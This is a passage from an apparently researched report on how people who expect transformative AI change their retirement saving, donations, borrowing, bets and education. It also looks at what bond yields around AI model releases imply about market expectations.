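Many believers share Hendrycks's objection to locking money away. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (February 2024), the programmer Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk, argued that people who avoid American retirement accounts because of AI are often making a mistake. He wrote that even an extreme optimist or pessimist has some chance of needing the money, and that savers can withdraw it more easily than most of them think.

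Two kinds of retirement account are common. With a traditional 401(k), a worker pays no income tax on the money she puts in, but pays tax when she takes it out. With a Roth account, she pays the tax first and then owes nothing on the growth or on withdrawals in retirement. If she takes money out of either account before she is 59½, she usually owes a 10% penalty on the part that counts as taxable income. Many employers also match part of what their workers put in.

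Putting off the tax helps people whose tax rate will fall. The financial planners interviewed in Morningstar's *Cody Garrett and Sean Mullaney* say this is true of most Americans, who pay less tax in retirement than they expect. It can also be true of someone who loses her job to a machine. Suppose a worker who pays 24% tax on her last dollars of income is deciding what to do with $1,000 of pay. The table shows how much she could eventually spend, ignoring investment growth and state taxes.

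| When she takes the money | No contribution | Traditional 401(k), no match | Traditional 401(k), employer adds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, while still paying 24% tax | $760 | $660 | $990 |
| Early, after losing her job, paying 12% | $760 | $780 | $1,170 |
| In retirement, paying 12% | $760 | $880 | $1,320 |

Without a match, changing her mind while she still has a good salary costs her $100. If she loses her job to AI and her tax rate drops, she comes out slightly ahead even after the penalty. With the match, she does better in every row, so a believer who turns it down gives up part of her pay. The contribution is a loss only if she dies before she can withdraw the money or becomes so rich that she doesn't need it.

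Kaufman pointed out several ways to avoid the early-withdrawal penalty. A worker who has left her employer can move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA and withdraw her own contributions without tax or penalty. She can also draw a fixed series of yearly payments, and there are exceptions for some kinds of hardship. In bankruptcy, creditors can't seize roughly the first $1.5 million in the accounts, and officials often ignore retirement savings when deciding who is poor enough for aid. Someone who expects a Singularity and a turbulent labour market should value these protections more than most.

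The table makes early withdrawal look easier than it is. Workers usually can't empty a 401(k) while still in the job, and some employers take back part of the match from people who leave within a few years. Hendrycks was also thinking of emergencies, when a withdrawal that takes three weeks to process would be little use. Someone who shares his worries could keep several months' expenses in cash and put the rest of their savings in the 401(k).

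The case for contributing also depends on the country. In Britain, savers generally can't draw on a private pension before 55 (57 from 2028) unless they are seriously ill. A British 30-year-old who thinks money will be useless by 2045 can't withdraw her contributions before then, while an American with the same forecast often can. The Briton therefore has a stronger reason to contribute only as much as her employer will match.

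### A donor who kept accounts

Two years after defending retirement accounts, Kaufman decided his own family should stop paying into them. He and his wife, Julia, have published their household spending every other year since 2014, so theirs is the best-documented case. Kaufman (2026) reported in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that they had given away half their income for a decade. In 2025 they drew on their savings and gave away 81%, or about $11,900 a month.

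They were still putting $4,300 a month into retirement accounts that year, the most they could contribute. Their net worth grew by 18% after inflation because share prices rose, even though they were giving so much away. Kaufman described roughly three possible futures, which resemble the extinction, abundance and ordinary scenarios. If things went very badly, he would wish they had done more to prevent it, and their savings would give them a better life only in an ordinary future. Because he thought an ordinary future was becoming unlikely, he concluded that they should stop contributing and donate the money instead.

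His forecasts had changed over the same period. In 2024 he saw about a 10% chance that AI, war or some other great event would make the world hard to recognise by 2026. In 2026 he saw a 55% chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI. The family's giving increased as his expectations did, a sequence that most of these anecdotes lack. The forecast may not have been the only cause, since he also thought that people enriched by AI would soon donate much more, and that money given earlier could help organisations prepare to use it. In dollars, the couple gave less than when he worked for a big technology company, which he left in 2022.

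Kaufman's numbers don't fit his three futures very well. He divided the 55% into 10% for disaster, 10% for a really good outcome and 35% for "weird futures" in which people are alive but things aren't clearly good. Those weird futures would include the lost-wages scenario, in which savings could matter a lot. He replied in a footnote that a bad future without extinction was probably the largest risk, but that he had trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would help much.

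That may be true for him. If the couple paid off their house, they would have about $1 million left and, with rent from their tenants, a raw income of about $100,000 a year. They can stop contributing and still be far better prepared for a future without wages than most people. The reasoning doesn't apply to someone with $40,000 saved. One commenter with much smaller savings felt slightly anxious after reading the post and wondered whether to donate less and build a more solid retirement plan.

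Kaufman's case also shows that people who save less don't necessarily spend more on themselves. Both families cut back on some form of long-term saving, but the Korineks took a holiday, while the Kaufmans spent under $1,000 a month on food for five people. An economist who looked only at their saving would miss this difference.

### Pensions on the Effective Altruism Forum

Kaufman's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of its members take short timelines seriously, and they have argued about pensions for years. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, Denkenberger (2025) proposed there that a person should estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before she retires, and save that percentage of what she would otherwise have saved.

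Under Denkenberger's rule, the woman in the saving example would save 25 if she saw an even chance of transformative AI. The formula gives 33, even if AI would always make her savings useless, because extra money is worth more to a retired person who has less of it. The gap is wider if savings would still be useful in some futures with transformative AI. Denkenberger acknowledged that his first calculations supported saving somewhat more than his rule, and that a basic income might be too small or might not exist. He defended the rule as easy to use, and added that most people on the forum were young enough to revise their plans later. He made exceptions for people who expected to lose their jobs soon and for those whose employers offered generous matching.

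The best-known pension story from the forum is second-hand. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, tobyj (2024) recalled a London party in the summer of 2022 where a cheerful AI alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension because they all doubted they would need it. The title goes further than the anecdote, because British employers have to enrol most workers in a pension automatically, and a worker who stays in at the minimum normally has 8% of part of her pay going into it. The researcher may have meant that his colleagues had opted out altogether, but tobyj didn't say that, and he warned that his memory was only so-so.

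A colleague's claim about everyone in an office is also unreliable, since few people know what their co-workers pay into their pensions. Tobyj wondered for weeks whether to put less into his own, but didn't report that he had. Two commenters answered that they were still contributing. A third regretted any money he had put into his "super", the Australian equivalent, because of AI models released that week. He said his median forecast had barely moved, but he now thought it less likely that AI would take a very long time. It is reasonable for a saver to focus on this, because a pension is most useful if AI does take that long. Another commenter suggested that people who work on preventing catastrophes could think of their pensions as a performance bonus.

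Many people describe a gradual change. A typical example is a 34-year-old commenter on thezvi's blog, who was thinking less about life after 60 and said retirement saving was "slowly going down" his list of priorities. People with something to confess or a joke to make are more likely to comment than people who save automatically from their pay each month, so a count of comments would be a poor guide to the whole forum.

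The large surveys of AI researchers cover when AI will arrive and how dangerous it may be, but not how respondents save. A survey could provide better evidence if it recorded each person's total saving, not just pension contributions, and compared researchers who expect a Singularity with colleagues of the same age and income. It would also need to follow the same people over a few years.

### Musk's advice not to save

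Soares expects that he may not live to retire, while Elon Musk expects people to be too rich to need a pension. In January 2026 Musk told the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." He predicted that AI would be more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030, and that humanoid robots would eventually outnumber people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expected production to rise so much that everyone could have whatever they wanted, including better medical care than anyone can get today. According to Dagens PS, he was still giving this advice in October.

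Musk said that saving would be irrelevant if "any of the things that we said" were true, a condition that HousingWire quoted but many reports left out. His conclusion doesn't follow, because AI could surpass all humans by 2030, as he predicts, while the profits go to the people who own the machines. Everyone else would benefit only through lower prices or an income from governments or owners. His conclusion therefore depends on a prediction about politics as well as several about technology.

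Most of Musk's critics focused on this point. Olivia Mitchell, who directs the Pension Research Council at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, objected that AI might create great wealth without spreading it to everyone, Dagens PS reports. She also called the advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026). A financial adviser writing for Fox News observed that even in the future Musk imagines, somebody still owns the platforms and collects the profits. Musk is one of those owners and would be rich even if other people lost their wages, so he risks nothing by giving this advice, and it reveals little about what someone without his shares should do.

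In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Allison Schrager disputed Musk's claim that nobody needs to save, arguing that it would be true only if AI kills everyone. She wrote that if AI resembles railways or electricity, growth may hardly accelerate, since it averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929, while those inventions were spreading. If AI disappoints, shares may fall and not recover for years. If it speeds up invention and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years.

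Schrager is persuasive about the first two futures but doesn't quite answer Musk about the third. A longer retirement needs more money only if food, housing and care still cost something, and Musk expects them to be almost free. Her best reply is that some things will stay scarce. She thinks old people will want human company as well as robot nurses, and carers' wages will probably rise. Land near the sea will also stay scarce. If everyone had a generous income, savings might still buy more of these things, but people without savings would be comfortable. Their main disagreement is about whether everyone would have that income, and neither gives much evidence about it.

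Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College, one of seven experts whom Business Insider consulted that January, called following Musk's advice "especially dangerous" because Social Security, the American state pension, faces a shortfall and will probably cut benefits, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*. The programme's trustees expect its retirement fund to run short in the early 2030s, within the period in which Musk expects abundance.

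A saver who waits to see who is right also gives something up. A 45-year-old who invests $500 a month until she is 65, and earns 5% a year after inflation, ends up with about $205,000. If she stops for the first ten years to see whether Musk was right, then resumes, she ends up with about $78,000. She has an extra $60,000 to spend in the meantime, and will be glad she spent it if abundance arrives. If it doesn't, she would have to save more than two and a half times as much each month to catch up.

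Many Americans save so little that they have little to cut back. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which fewer than half of adults said they could pay an unexpected $2,000 bill from savings. Those with workplace plans seem to be saving more than ever. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Automatic Enrollment, Tax Fears, and the 401(k) Surge*, Mitchell discusses record saving rates in plans run by the investment company Fidelity, and the influence of employer incentives and worries about Social Security. Automatic enrolment also keeps workers contributing by default, so a worker who becomes convinced that the Singularity is near will go on saving for retirement unless they change their contributions.

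## What bond markets and bets show about expectations

Investors in government bonds decide every day what interest they will accept for lending money for ten to fifty years, whereas workers rarely revisit their pension contributions. These investors have trillions of dollars at stake, and few of them are AI forecasters. Anyone who expects money to become useless before a bond matures should demand a high interest rate to buy it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea to infer what investors expected of AI in a January 2023 essay, which they turned into an academic paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

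### From one saver's choice to an interest rate

If enough people save less because they expect extinction or abundance, the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) should rise. Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates to share prices because both expectations push rates up. A chipmaker's shares should rise if investors expect abundance and fall if they expect extinction, so a steady share price could hide strong expectations of both.

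To see how large the effect should be, take a woman who spends *c*₀ this year and expects to spend *c*₁ next year. An extra unit of spending is worth *c*^(−σ) to her, where σ measures how fast extra money loses its value as she gets richer. When σ is 1, she has the logarithmic utility of the saver in the earlier example. She is slightly impatient, so she discounts next year's satisfaction at a rate δ. There is also a probability *p* that everyone dies before she can spend what she has saved. If she lends one unit at interest rate *r*, she is just willing to do it when

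*c*₀^(−σ) = (1 + *r*)(1 − *p*) *c*₁^(−σ) / (1 + δ)

The left side is the satisfaction she gives up now, and the right side is what she can expect in return. If her spending grows at a rate *g*, then *c*₁ equals *c*₀(1 + *g*), and the equation becomes

1 + *r* = (1 + δ)(1 + *g*)^σ / (1 − *p*)

For small numbers this is very close to *r* = δ + *p* + σ*g*. Economists usually combine impatience and the risk of death into one term, ρ = δ + *p*, which gives the formula that Chow and colleagues used:

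*r* = ρ + σ*g*

With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an economy that grows by 2% a year should have a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone knew that growth was about to jump to 30%, a common benchmark for transformative AI, the rate should jump to 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so if growth stayed at 2% but people came to see a 5% risk of extinction each year, the rate should rise from 3% to about 8%. Growth of 7% with no added risk would produce the same rate, so a high interest rate alone would not show whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction.

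### The low rates of 2022

Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. The American 30-year real rate averaged only 0.7% in 2022, according to Chow and colleagues. It was below zero in March and ended the year at 1.6%. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real rate of −2.4%. A buyer who paid £1,000 and held it for all 50 years would get back about £300 in purchasing power. Anyone who expected either riches or extinction before 2070 would seem to have had little reason to buy it.

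British pension funds owe pensions that rise with prices, and they buy inflation-linked bonds to match those promises at almost any yield. So the price of such a bond reflects pension rules as well as expectations about the world in 2070.

Chow and colleagues also checked whether real rates had tracked growth in the past. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The 2023 paper found a similar link using professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. Under the past pattern, the ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of about 2.6% a year, far short of an economic revolution. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of observations, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together. Real rates in the data also never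 went above 5%, so applying the pattern to 30% growth requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely for decades, in which case people with short timelines should lengthen them, or investors were wrong, and a believer could profit from their mistake. They leaned towards the first, since many people compete to find mispriced bonds, but they regarded their argument as only one input to a forecast.

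### Why rates have risen since

Real rates have since risen a long way, with the 30-year rate roughly doubling in the four years to November 2026. On 23 November 2026, American inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.78% over ten years and 3.19% over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German finance site. Four days earlier, the ten-year bonds sold at a government auction with a yield of 2.903%, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) describes as the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

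Most of the rise has ordinary explanations. American consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December. The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) attributes the year's higher yields to inflation, a resilient economy and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING estimate AI caused about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly by leading investors to expect faster growth. The ten-year real rate rose by about one percentage point over the year. If AI also caused a fifth of that rise, it added about 0.2 points, which in the formula with σ = 1 corresponds to growth of 2.2% a year instead of 2%.

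AI also raises interest rates for reasons that have little to do with a Singularity. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise in real borrowing costs across major economies to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. A company that borrows billions to build data centres competes with other borrowers for savings, and it will do so if it expects good profits in an otherwise ordinary economy. Chow and colleagues' argument is about households that save less because they expect to be rich or dead. It is impossible to tell from a higher interest rate alone which of these caused it.

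Events in October 2026 show how hard it is to separate the causes of a change in yields. In one week the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5%, and the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 17 basis points, or 0.17 percentage points. If hopes for AI had been holding yields up, we would expect roughly this result when those hopes faded. But investors often sell shares and buy government bonds when they are frightened, whatever the reason. On 22 October some yields fell by as much as 20 basis points, and The Straits Times' *Treasuries surge as worldwide worries spark rush to safety* cites a debt crisis in France and attacks in Saudi Arabia alongside the fall in AI shares.

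In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real interest rate, which was 2.75% when he looked on 31 March 2026, was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic. He still concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within five or ten years, and perhaps not within twenty. He said interest rates could not settle smaller questions, such as whether growth would be 5% instead of 3%.

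Corporate spending points to bolder expectations. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and infer that the companies expect a productivity boom, though with great uncertainty. Executives at these companies may be more optimistic than the average bond investor. They may also be spending heavily because they fear falling behind one another.

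### What happened to yields when new models came out

Interest rates depend on wars, budgets and central banks as well as AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, then both economists at MIT, tried to isolate AI's effect by studying how yields changed around the release of major models. They used releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The formula predicts that long-term yields will rise if a new model makes transformative AI seem closer.

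Instead, yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average and stayed lower for at least fifteen trading days. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test. They pretended the models had come out on randomly chosen days, measured how yields changed around those days, and repeated this many times. If random dates seldom produce a fall as large as the real dates do, chance is a poor explanation. The test assumes that companies don't time their releases around other events that move bond prices.

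Andrews and Farboodi then used a version of the interest-rate formula to interpret the fall. They concluded that the average release had led investors to expect slower growth, to see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The extreme outcomes are extinction and abundance, which they call "doom" and "bliss". If the whole fall came from a change in the perceived chance of these outcomes, the average release lowered the yearly probability investors assigned to them by 0.132 percentage points.

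The newest version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, dates from July 2026 and covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Its main sample leaves out DeepSeek, but yields still fell. This result was tested against 5,000 sets of random dates, with a correction for having examined many bonds. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, was 0.039 for a window of fifteen trading days on either side of a release. For a window of thirty days it was 0.132, which most economists would not consider statistically significant.

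Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The site's median date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time, gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.120. The pattern held when they removed any single release, but removing certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

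This result fits the simple theory poorly, because yields fell most when AI seemed to be progressing faster. If the formula is right, investors responded to faster progress by expecting slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. The size of the total fall is also hard to believe. Over 30 releases, it would mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 percentage points. Their estimate in 2022 would have had to be at least that high, or about 59% over thirty years, even though the entire 30-year real rate was then below 2%. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimates look surprisingly large and that the model behind them is unrealistic.

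Other results also suggest that extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would both become worthless if money did. If only the chance of that had changed, their relative price should have stayed the same, but long-term ordinary bonds gained value compared with inflation-linked ones. Investors may have expected AI to keep inflation down. More puzzlingly, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. News about AI that affects 20-year government bonds should probably affect Nvidia's shares too, although investors may have anticipated that effect earlier.

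The closest thing to a replication is Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren confirmed that yields fell around releases of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that closed models concentrate the profits from AI in fewer hands. But the paper reanalyzes the same few years of bond prices, so it isn't independent confirmation.

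The economist Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, interpreted the fall in yields as a sign that investors expected faster growth. When the economy grows faster, American tax revenue rises much more than spending does, so the government's debt becomes safer and lenders accept a lower yield. By their calculation, an extra tenth of a percentage point of yearly growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower ordinary yields by about 70 basis points. The 9-basis-point fall they measured over fifteen days therefore implies that the average release raised expected growth by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is much easier to believe than the other estimates.

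There is also evidence against this account. If American debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it did. Default insurance doesn't cover the risk that a government will reduce its debt through inflation, but inflation-linked bonds protect their owners from that risk, and yields on those bonds fell too.

### When AI enriches some people and not others

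The formula treats everyone as one average saver. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, dropped that assumption in two papers and reached opposite conclusions about interest rates.

Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI replaces all human workers and their wages go to whoever controls the AI. Maresca assumed that a household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives. In his main case, the share is proportional to capital, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. People who expect this have a strong reason to save beforehand, as they do in the lost-wages scenario.

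Much of this saving achieves nothing. Suppose two households own 100 each. If one cuts its spending and reaches 110, it will control 52% of the AI labour. If both do this, each will still control half, despite having lived more frugally. Maresca compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

In Maresca's model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, even though more saving would normally lower them. Rates rise because only ownership of capital secures a share of the AI labour, so a household that lends its money gives up part of its claim and demands high interest in return. Meanwhile, households buy so much capital that the return on machines and buildings falls.

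The size of the effect depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every household believes the forecasts of people who follow AI closely, though Maresca acknowledges that the average household probably doesn't. The second is that the technology arrives without warning. A bondholder who saw it coming could sell her bonds and buy shares in time, so she would need much less compensation for holding bonds. Adam Gleave, who bought shares in AI infrastructure as protection for his wages, behaves somewhat like a household in this model, but a few people like him would not move interest rates.

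Maresca's 2026 paper found that transformative AI could instead lower rates. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return investors get for owning shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may gain nothing or lose their wages.

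This matters because *g* in the original formula is the growth of the lender's own spending. A worker with σ = 1 and ρ = 1% might expect her spending to shrink by 3% a year as AI replaces her. She would then accept a real rate of −2%, because she needs to save for a poorer future. If people like her set the price of government bonds, rates will fall as AI improves, even while the economy booms. This would explain why yields fell around the releases that seemed to bring general AI closer.

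Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection from inequality and thought it overrated. They argued that rich investors influence bond prices more than poor ones, so rates should rise if the rich expect to become much richer. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. The first argument is weaker if the rich mostly hold shares and leave safe bonds to more cautious savers. The second may be true eventually, but a worker can lose her wages years before cheaper goods or a government payment make up for the loss.

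Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, raised a separate objection. The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, but AI could also create things that money can't buy today. If a treatment that restores youth will go on sale in 2045 for $200,000, a 50-year-old has a good reason to save for it. People who expected such inventions would save more, and interest rates could fall.

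### How much the rates rule out

Even where the formula holds, long-term yields are less sensitive to AI than the jump from 3% to 31% suggests, because that example assumes certainty. If investors see a probability *q* that extinction or abundance will make money useless before a bond matures in *n* years, they will want a higher yield to make up for that risk. The increase is about (1 − *q*)^(−1/*n*) − 1.

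| Chance that money is useless before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year real rate | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 26 points | 8.0 points |

An even chance of extinction or shared abundance within ten years should add about seven percentage points to the ten-year rate. That rate was 2.78% in November 2026, so we can safely infer that most of the money in the bond market did not belong to people who thought the chance was anywhere near even. This was even clearer in 2022, and it is the best-supported part of the argument.

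The inference is much weaker over thirty years. An even chance by 2056 should add only 2.3 points, and the formula can easily be wrong by that much. For an ordinary economy with 2% growth, it predicts a real rate of 3%, but the 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022. Something missing from the formula, such as demand from pension funds or a general wish for safety, was holding rates down by more than two points. At either horizon, the effects of inflation and government borrowing would hide the effect of a 10% chance.

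Low rates also can't show that investors reject the lost-wages scenario, because that scenario raises rates in one of Maresca's models and lowers them in the other. The high rates of late 2026 can't show that investors have started to expect a Singularity, either. Andrews and Farboodi's work does suggest that AI news affects the bond market, but one group of economists can explain the same fall in yields by lower growth, another by higher growth and a third by greater inequality.

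Halperin thinks markets are good at predicting the future, which would be a reason for believers in a Singularity to defer to bond investors, but markets can be slow to respond to something unfamiliar. American shares reached a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost a third of their value in five weeks.

Prices stay accurate because people who spot a mistake can profit from it, which is difficult in this case. Someone who expects a Singularity and thinks real rates are too low can sell borrowed bonds and hope to buy them back for less. She gains only if other investors come to agree with her while money is still useful. If an AI kills everyone before they do, she earns nothing despite being right, and if AI makes everyone rich, her profit hardly matters.

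An investor who bets against the market also has to keep the bet going until other investors change their minds, which may take decades. Investors who bet on higher Japanese interest rates from the 1990s onwards lost money so reliably that traders named the bet "the widow-maker". A fund manager who loses money for five years will probably lose her clients long before she is proved right. Chow and colleagues estimated that if the market was wrong about AI, investors could make $1 trillion in American government bonds alone, but they can collect it only if the market corrects soon enough.

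A successful bet wouldn't show that a believer in the Singularity was right. Someone who sold a 30-year zero-coupon inflation-linked bond at the end of 2022 could have bought it back in November 2026 for over a quarter less after inflation. Even if she had made the trade because of AI, she would have profited mainly from higher inflation, government deficits and central-bank decisions.

### Bets on the end of the world

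Two people who disagree about extinction can bet with each other instead of trading bonds. The sceptic has to pay first, because the believer couldn't collect after everyone had died. If the world survives, the believer pays the money back with interest.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, announced a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation.

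Both men could think they had a good deal. If each could earn 2% a year after inflation elsewhere, $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. At that rate, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks there is more than a 35% chance that AI will end the world before he has to pay the $200. Caplan expects to gain if he thinks the chance is lower. A $100 bet is not good evidence of a precise forecast, however. Yudkowsky presented it partly as a joke about Caplan's record of winning his bets, and he warned that it did not necessarily represent a firm opinion.

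Larger bets are harder to arrange because the sceptic has to trust the believer to repay. Caplan has to rely on Yudkowsky to have $200 in 2030 and to hand it over. For $200,000, a sceptic would want security, such as money in a locked account or a claim on a house. But a believer who locks away $200,000 to receive $100,000 has less to spend before the end than if she had not bet. Only someone with a good reputation, or with property she can pledge and keep using, can borrow much this way.

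Bank loans are another way to borrow, but they suit the purpose badly because repayment starts within weeks. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that everyone will die within ten years, with the danger spread evenly over that time. She borrows $20,000 for five years at 12% interest and owes about $445 a month. She will probably live to make most of the payments. Weighted by the chance that she is alive to make each one, they add up to about $20,000, so on average she repays as much as she borrowed. Even someone who thinks the danger is very high therefore gains almost nothing from the loan, before considering what would happen if she were wrong.

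A long mortgage is closer to Caplan's terms, because the borrower repays most of it late. A believer who already has one at a low rate might reasonably stop making extra payments. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who disagreed with the market could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. This was most attractive when governments could borrow at real rates near zero, though individuals and charities always paid more. By late 2026, the American government was paying a real rate of about 3%.

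A believer may also have nothing to buy that would justify the risk of borrowing. An extra $50,000 would buy most people some pleasant holidays, and a second $50,000 would add less. If the world survives, she could lose her house over the debt. She may also object, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, to taking money from a lender who doesn't know why she expects not to repay it. Her refusal to borrow is therefore poor evidence that she doubts her forecast.

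Debt is most dangerous in the lost-wages scenario. Extinction would cancel it and abundance would make it easy to repay, but a person who lost her wages would still owe the money. Someone who gives that scenario even a 20% chance has a good reason to pay off her debts early, however likely she thinks the other two are.

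## Study, careers and protest

Years spent at university cannot be recovered, unlike money invested in bonds. James Miller predicted in 2008 that people who expect a Singularity would avoid long courses of study, and since 2023 reporters have found a few students who left university because of AI. Other believers have resigned from AI companies, given up shares or stopped eating in protest, and some have joined the companies they fear.

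### Students who left university

Joshua Clymer was in his second year of mathematics and computer science at Columbia University when he decided to take a gap year in autumn 2022. The following year he told Marketplace that he didn't think he would go back. He thought AI would very likely replace most jobs within two decades, and he asked a former classmate what the point of studying was when there would be no computer science job afterward. He was spending part of the year at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, because he wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he still could.

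Clymer stayed in the field. According to METR's *Josh Clymer*, he was a project manager at the Center and then worked at METR, where he studied how AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. MATS's *Joshua Clymer*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, places him at the nonprofit Redwood Research, where he worked on safety cases (structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe). MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, a student group's page, lists "Josh Clymer (OpenAI)" among the group's recent guests, so he had apparently moved to OpenAI, which builds advanced AI, by autumn 2026.

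Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left before finishing. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, in an interview that Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* summarised. She thought most of the ways AI might develop would end in human extinction. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return to MIT. In spring 2026 she was still writing a newsletter about AI safety.

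Both students behaved partly as Miller predicted, but neither used the time to enjoy life while it lasted. Instead, they left their training to do work they could start at once. Carriers of the Huntington's mutation who leave college can rarely do anything about the disease, whereas Clymer and Blair thought they might change the outcome.

These cases can't show how common such decisions are. Clymer shared an office with a former Stanford student who had also left because AI was advancing so fast, so all three students worked for the same small nonprofit. Any reporter looking for believers there would have met them. They had also attended famous universities, which makes leaving less risky, and a student who left and regretted it would be less likely to give an interview. Futurism mentions that many students were leaving to join AI start-ups at the time. Some may have expected a Singularity,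 but others probably just saw a chance to get rich.

A student in Blair's position could also have tried AI safety work for a year before deciding whether to leave, though she would have had less time for it than a full-time employee. MIT AI Alignment runs an eight-week introduction to AI safety in groups of about ten, with no homework, so that students can take it alongside a full course load. The organization also gives its members office space and computing power for research.

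### A degree that may stop paying

The following example is this report's own, with round numbers. A degree costs a student 200 (in thousands of dollars), including the wages she loses while studying. It then adds 30 a year to her earnings for 40 years, starting in year 5. Each year there is a chance *h* that this premium ends for good, because AI kills everyone, makes everyone rich or does graduates' work more cheaply. On average the degree brings in

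30 × [(1 − *h*)⁵ + (1 − *h*)⁶ + … + (1 − *h*)⁴⁴]

| Yearly chance that the premium ends | Average extra earnings | Gain after the cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 750 | 550 |
| 5% | 405 | 205 |
| 9% | 203 | About 0 |
| 15% | 89 | −111 |

If a student doesn't discount later earnings, her degree breaks even when the yearly chance of the graduate pay premium disappearing is about 9%. That is a gloomy forecast for graduates, because it means an even chance that the premium will be gone a little over seven years after she enrols. If she discounts those earnings by 3% a year, the break-even chance falls to between 6% and 7%.

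The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. Even if AGI always ended the extra pay that graduates earn at once, the risk of losing it would be roughly 2% a year, and a degree would still be an excellent investment. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving before 2028 would not have a good financial reason to enrol.

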